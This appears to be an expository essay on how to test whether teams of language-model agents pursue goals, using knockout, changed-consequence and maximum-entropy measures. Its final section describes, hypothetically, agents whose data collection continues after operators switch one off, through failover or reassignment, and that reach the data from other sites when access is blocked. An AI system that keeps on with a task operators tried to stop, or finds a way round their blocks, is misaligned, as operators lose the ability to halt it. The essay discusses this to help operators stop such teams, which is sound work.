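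A bottle cap doesn't qualify either, although it keeps water in a bottle, because a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to return. Much of the slack in agent teams is like this. When a vote of 10 to 5 survives the loss of four members, the result never changes, so the team has nothing to restore. To test for persistence, an experimenter would have to disturb the result itself, for example by deleting finished work, and see whether the team restores it.

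A knockout disturbs the agents doing the work rather than the thing they are working on. Flint points out that a system can cope well with one kind of disturbance and badly with the other. A robot carrying a vase to a table may correct for a shove to the vase, but cutting one wire can stop the robot completely, even though it was pursuing a goal until then. Failure to recover from a knockout is therefore weak evidence that a team had no goal. MetaGPT, for example, was supposed to produce the same software before and after Lee and colleagues added failover and review, but it coped with terminated agents only after the change.

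### Self-repair without a target

Recovery may require very little, because self-repair in a language model can come from normalisation or a counterweight, and neither needs a representation of the answer the model is supposed to give.

A counterweight can produce apparent recovery without having a target. Suppose a component adds 1 logit to a token, and a counterweight subtracts 0.4 logits for every logit the component adds, so together they add 0.6. Ablating the component lowers the total by 0.6 logits instead of 1, which looks like partial recovery. But if the component's contribution rose from 1 to 1.5, the total would rise by only 0.3 instead of 0.5. The counterweight shrinks every change by 40%, whatever its starting point or direction, and the intact output looks like a target only because the experimenter compares every result with it.

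Other couplings do have something like a target. In the toy network with output x + f, a component that adds f = u − x keeps the output at u, whatever happens to x. A simple heating controller works similarly when it supplies heat in proportion to the gap between the set temperature and the room's. Recovery alone therefore can't distinguish a goal from a fixed coupling.

Defenders of the behavioural criteria can reply that these criteria never required a representation. *Agency as Internal Control* states that goal-directedness requires no intentionality, and McShea and Babcock challenge the sharp division between systems that can intend or prefer things and systems that can't. Flint also treats this as a matter of degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is a weak optimizing system, because it still reaches the bottom if it is moved, but not if a barrier blocks its path. Adding a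 robot that can lift the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. On this view, a network with self-repair can be slightly goal-directed, and a resourceful team of agents much more so.

This position is consistent, but it makes the conclusion less informative. A thermostat qualifies as goal-directed, since it brings a room back to 20°C after someone opens a window and reaches 20°C from many starting temperatures. If a team is goal-directed only in this sense, we can't infer that it will look for another method when its usual one fails, or that it will stop when the result is no longer useful. Most people would want to know these things about a group with a goal.

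Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, set stricter criteria for genuinely goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action to compensate for disturbances or try other strategies, and end it in a meaningful way, for example by recognising success or giving up coherently. Recovery after a knockout is evidence for at most the adjustment. A team that kept rewriting a program that had already passed every test would fail the third criterion, however well it coped with losing members.

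### Would it act differently if its actions had different consequences?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. This criterion doesn't depend on recovery. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

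The thermostat fails this test. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, the same way. The trained system usually can't adapt after training ends, but the training process would have produced different behaviour in a different environment.

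Their main example is a mouse between two squares on slippery ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that heads left succeeds 30% of the time. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, the success rates for left and right swap. A mouse that moves to get the cheese should then start heading left, provided it has had a chance to learn of the change. A mouse that always heads right did equally well before the change but now succeeds only 30% of the time.

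Kenton and colleagues add two checks, each of which cuts a causal link. The first makes the cheese independent of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, its position was only a means of getting cheese. The second removes every effect of the mouse's choice. If its behaviour still changes with the location of the cheese, the change can't be an attempt to get the cheese, since nothing the mouse does makes any difference.

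Self-repair within a single run of a network fails the main test. The backup heads in GPT-2 small copy "Mary" when the name movers are removed, but they receive no information during that run about how the answer will be used. They would still copy the name if a correct answer did harm. Retraining the model on text where "Mary" was wrong might change the couplings, but any adaptation to consequences would then come from the training process.

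The test could give either result for a team of language-model agents. The agents' weights are usually fixed during a task too, but an agent can read an error message or a note about a change and choose a different action. Whether a particular team does this is an empirical question.

### Changing what is useful after a knockout

The invented fault-finding team illustrates how such an experiment would work. When agent A is missing, agent B reads the code instead, and the team still usually names the faulty file.

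Suppose a repair tool fixes whichever file the team names, and the agents can see whether the fault is gone. The experimenter then changes the tool so that it can't edit files but will restore an earlier version of the whole program if the team names the last version that worked. If the remaining agents are working to get rid of the fault, they should stop looking for the file and look for that version. If B simply reads code whenever A's scores are missing, the team will go back to naming a file, even though that no longer helps.

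The experimenter should make the same change with A present, because a team might fail to adapt for reasons unrelated to the recovery.

| With A, after the change | Without A, after the change | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Names a version | Names a version | The agents act to remove the fault, with or without A |
| Names a version | Names a file | The recovery follows a fixed routine, or the team needed A to adapt |
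| Names a file | Names a file | The agents follow a routine or haven't noticed the change |
| Names a file | Names a version | Losing A disrupted a routine and led the others to reconsider |

The agents need a fair chance to notice the change, through a failed repair or a message that describes what the tool now does. The message shouldn't tell them to name a version, because that would test whether they follow instructions. The experimenter also needs to confirm, in a separate trial, that B and C can identify the right version when asked. Otherwise a team that pursued the repair but lacked the skill would look like one with a fixed routine.

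The check that removes every effect of an action also works for agents. The experimenter could tell B that the program will ignore B's scores for this task, and make that true. The experimenter would also have to block any other way B could influence the result, such as advising C. If B still starts reading the code whenever A is missing, its response doesn't depend on being able to improve the answer.

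### How strongly does behaviour support a goal?

The changed-consequences test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how goal-directed a system is. MEG builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

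To calculate MEG, we first choose a possible goal. For each level of success at that goal, we construct the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. We then take the model that best predicts what the system actually does and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = average log(probability the model gave to the chosen action) − log(1 / number of possible actions)

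MEG adds up the scores of separate decisions. MacDermott and colleagues apply it to a mouse that can see which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing between the two directions, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

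We can apply the measure to the fault-finding team after it has lost A. To keep the arithmetic simple, we consider only whether the team answers with a file name or a version, not whether the answer is correct. The proposed goal is to give the kind of answer that the repair tool can use. The table compares two sets of tasks. In the first, only file names are useful. In the second, file names are useful in half the tasks and versions in the other half. The agents can see which kind of answer is useful in each task.

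| Team's behaviour without A | MEG when only files are useful | MEG when files or versions may be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Always names a file | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always gives the useful kind of answer | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gives the useful kind 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the original tasks, the routine gets the same score as the team that adapts. We can tell them apart only by varying the consequences. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG only describes behaviour in the situations observed, and they suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit that behaviour.

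The score also depends on which results we consider. The team that always names a file scores 0.69 in both sets of tasks if the proposed goal is "name a file". Any system with a fixed behaviour looks perfectly directed at its own actions, which is why MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. The goal has to concern an effect of those actions, such as whether the fault has gone. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it, so we also have to check whether the team is bringing the result about or preventing it.

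Achieving an easy goal is weak evidence that a group pursues it. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as success from one square to as many as four. As the area grew, the best behaviour for that goal scored lower on goal-directedness, because more ways of acting would have succeeded. Similarly, if a team has so much slack that almost any response to a knockout would preserve its result, its recovery is weak evidence of a goal. But a low score doesn't rule out a goal, because the team may be pursuing one we didn't measure.

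MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in small simulations. Using it requires running different behaviours in the environment as well as watching the system. Applying it to agents that exchange free text would be much harder than the example suggests.

### A group's goal or the same instruction in every prompt

If the fault-finding team passes the test and switches to naming versions, the reason may be that every agent's prompt contains the sentence "Get the fault fixed". In that case, each agent adapts on its own, and we don't need a group-level goal to explain why the team adapts.

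Kenton and colleagues' method can't currently make this distinction. They consider a game in which a person and a robot both work for what the person wants, although only the person knows what that is. Because the two share a goal, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and leave the correction to future work. A team whose members all have the same instruction would raise the same problem.

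A group can also pursue a result that no member directly aims for. Kenton and colleagues describe a common design in reinforcement learning with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic's only goal is to accurately predict the reward for each possible action, and the actor's only goal is to choose the action that the critic rates highest. Together they steer towards high reward. In a detailed model they are two agents with different goals, and in a coarser model they are one agent with an incentive to control the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate.

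They warn against a third description, in which only the critic is an agent, because it would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the system isn't trying to influence the reward. Examining the members of a team one at a time could lead to the same mistake.

An experimenter could look for a goal of this kind by giving each agent a narrow task, such as "score the files using the error logs", without mentioning repairs. If the team still switches to naming versions, the switch may come from how the agents work together. But a capable model may also guess the purpose from its task and adopt it. The agents' messages might show whether one agent did this and told the others.

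*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests directly whether a team is more than a collection of individuals. The agents played a guessing game in which they couldn't talk to each other and received only minimal feedback about the group. The test measures how much information the agents' earlier behaviour gives about what happens later, and how much of that information, called synergy, appears only when we look at several agents together. For example, if two players each choose 0 or 1 at random and win only when their choices differ, neither choice alone predicts the result, but both together predict it exactly.

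In *Emergent Coordination*, giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between the agents. When the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do, their behaviour became complementary in a way that served the group's goal. The paper reports that baselines without coordination couldn't account for the results. So putting the same instruction in every prompt can create organisation at the level of the group, and a shared instruction and group-level organisation aren't always competing explanations. But synergy is evidence of coordination and doesn't by itself show that the group pursues a goal, because a coordinated group may keep to its old routine when the consequences change.

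Where the goal is stored affects how easily someone can change it. Flint compares a robot, whose goal may be stored in a few memory cells, with a tree, which carries its genetic code in every cell. A small edit can redirect the robot, but changing the shape of the tree's leaves would require editing the code throughout the tree. Similarly, if only the coordinator's prompt contains a team's goal, changing that prompt may redirect every agent, but if every agent has its own copy, changing one prompt may only produce a dissenter that the others outvote or ignore.

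### Stopping what a group is doing

If operators discover that an agent is collecting personal data from a website and switch the agent off, the collection may continue whether or not the team has a goal. Another agent may find the unfinished task on a shared board, a coordinator may reassign it, or failover may start a replacement. In a system like MA-Mesh, a replacement is triggered when an agent stops responding. If several agents were already collecting the same data, the collection continues as long as the others keep working as before.

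It is therefore safer to target whatever all these routes depend on. Operators can withdraw the task, suspend failover and block access to the website for every agent, or stop the whole team at once. Afterwards they should check whether anything is still collecting data, because they can't tell that from a list of stopped agents.

Whether the group has a goal matters most after operators have closed one route to the data. A fixed failover rule can't produce a new one, but agents that adapt to consequences may get the data from a different site, much as Flint's robot lifts the ball over a barrier. Such agents may also stop on their own if they learn that the data is no longer useful, while a fixed rule would keep replacing the missing collector.
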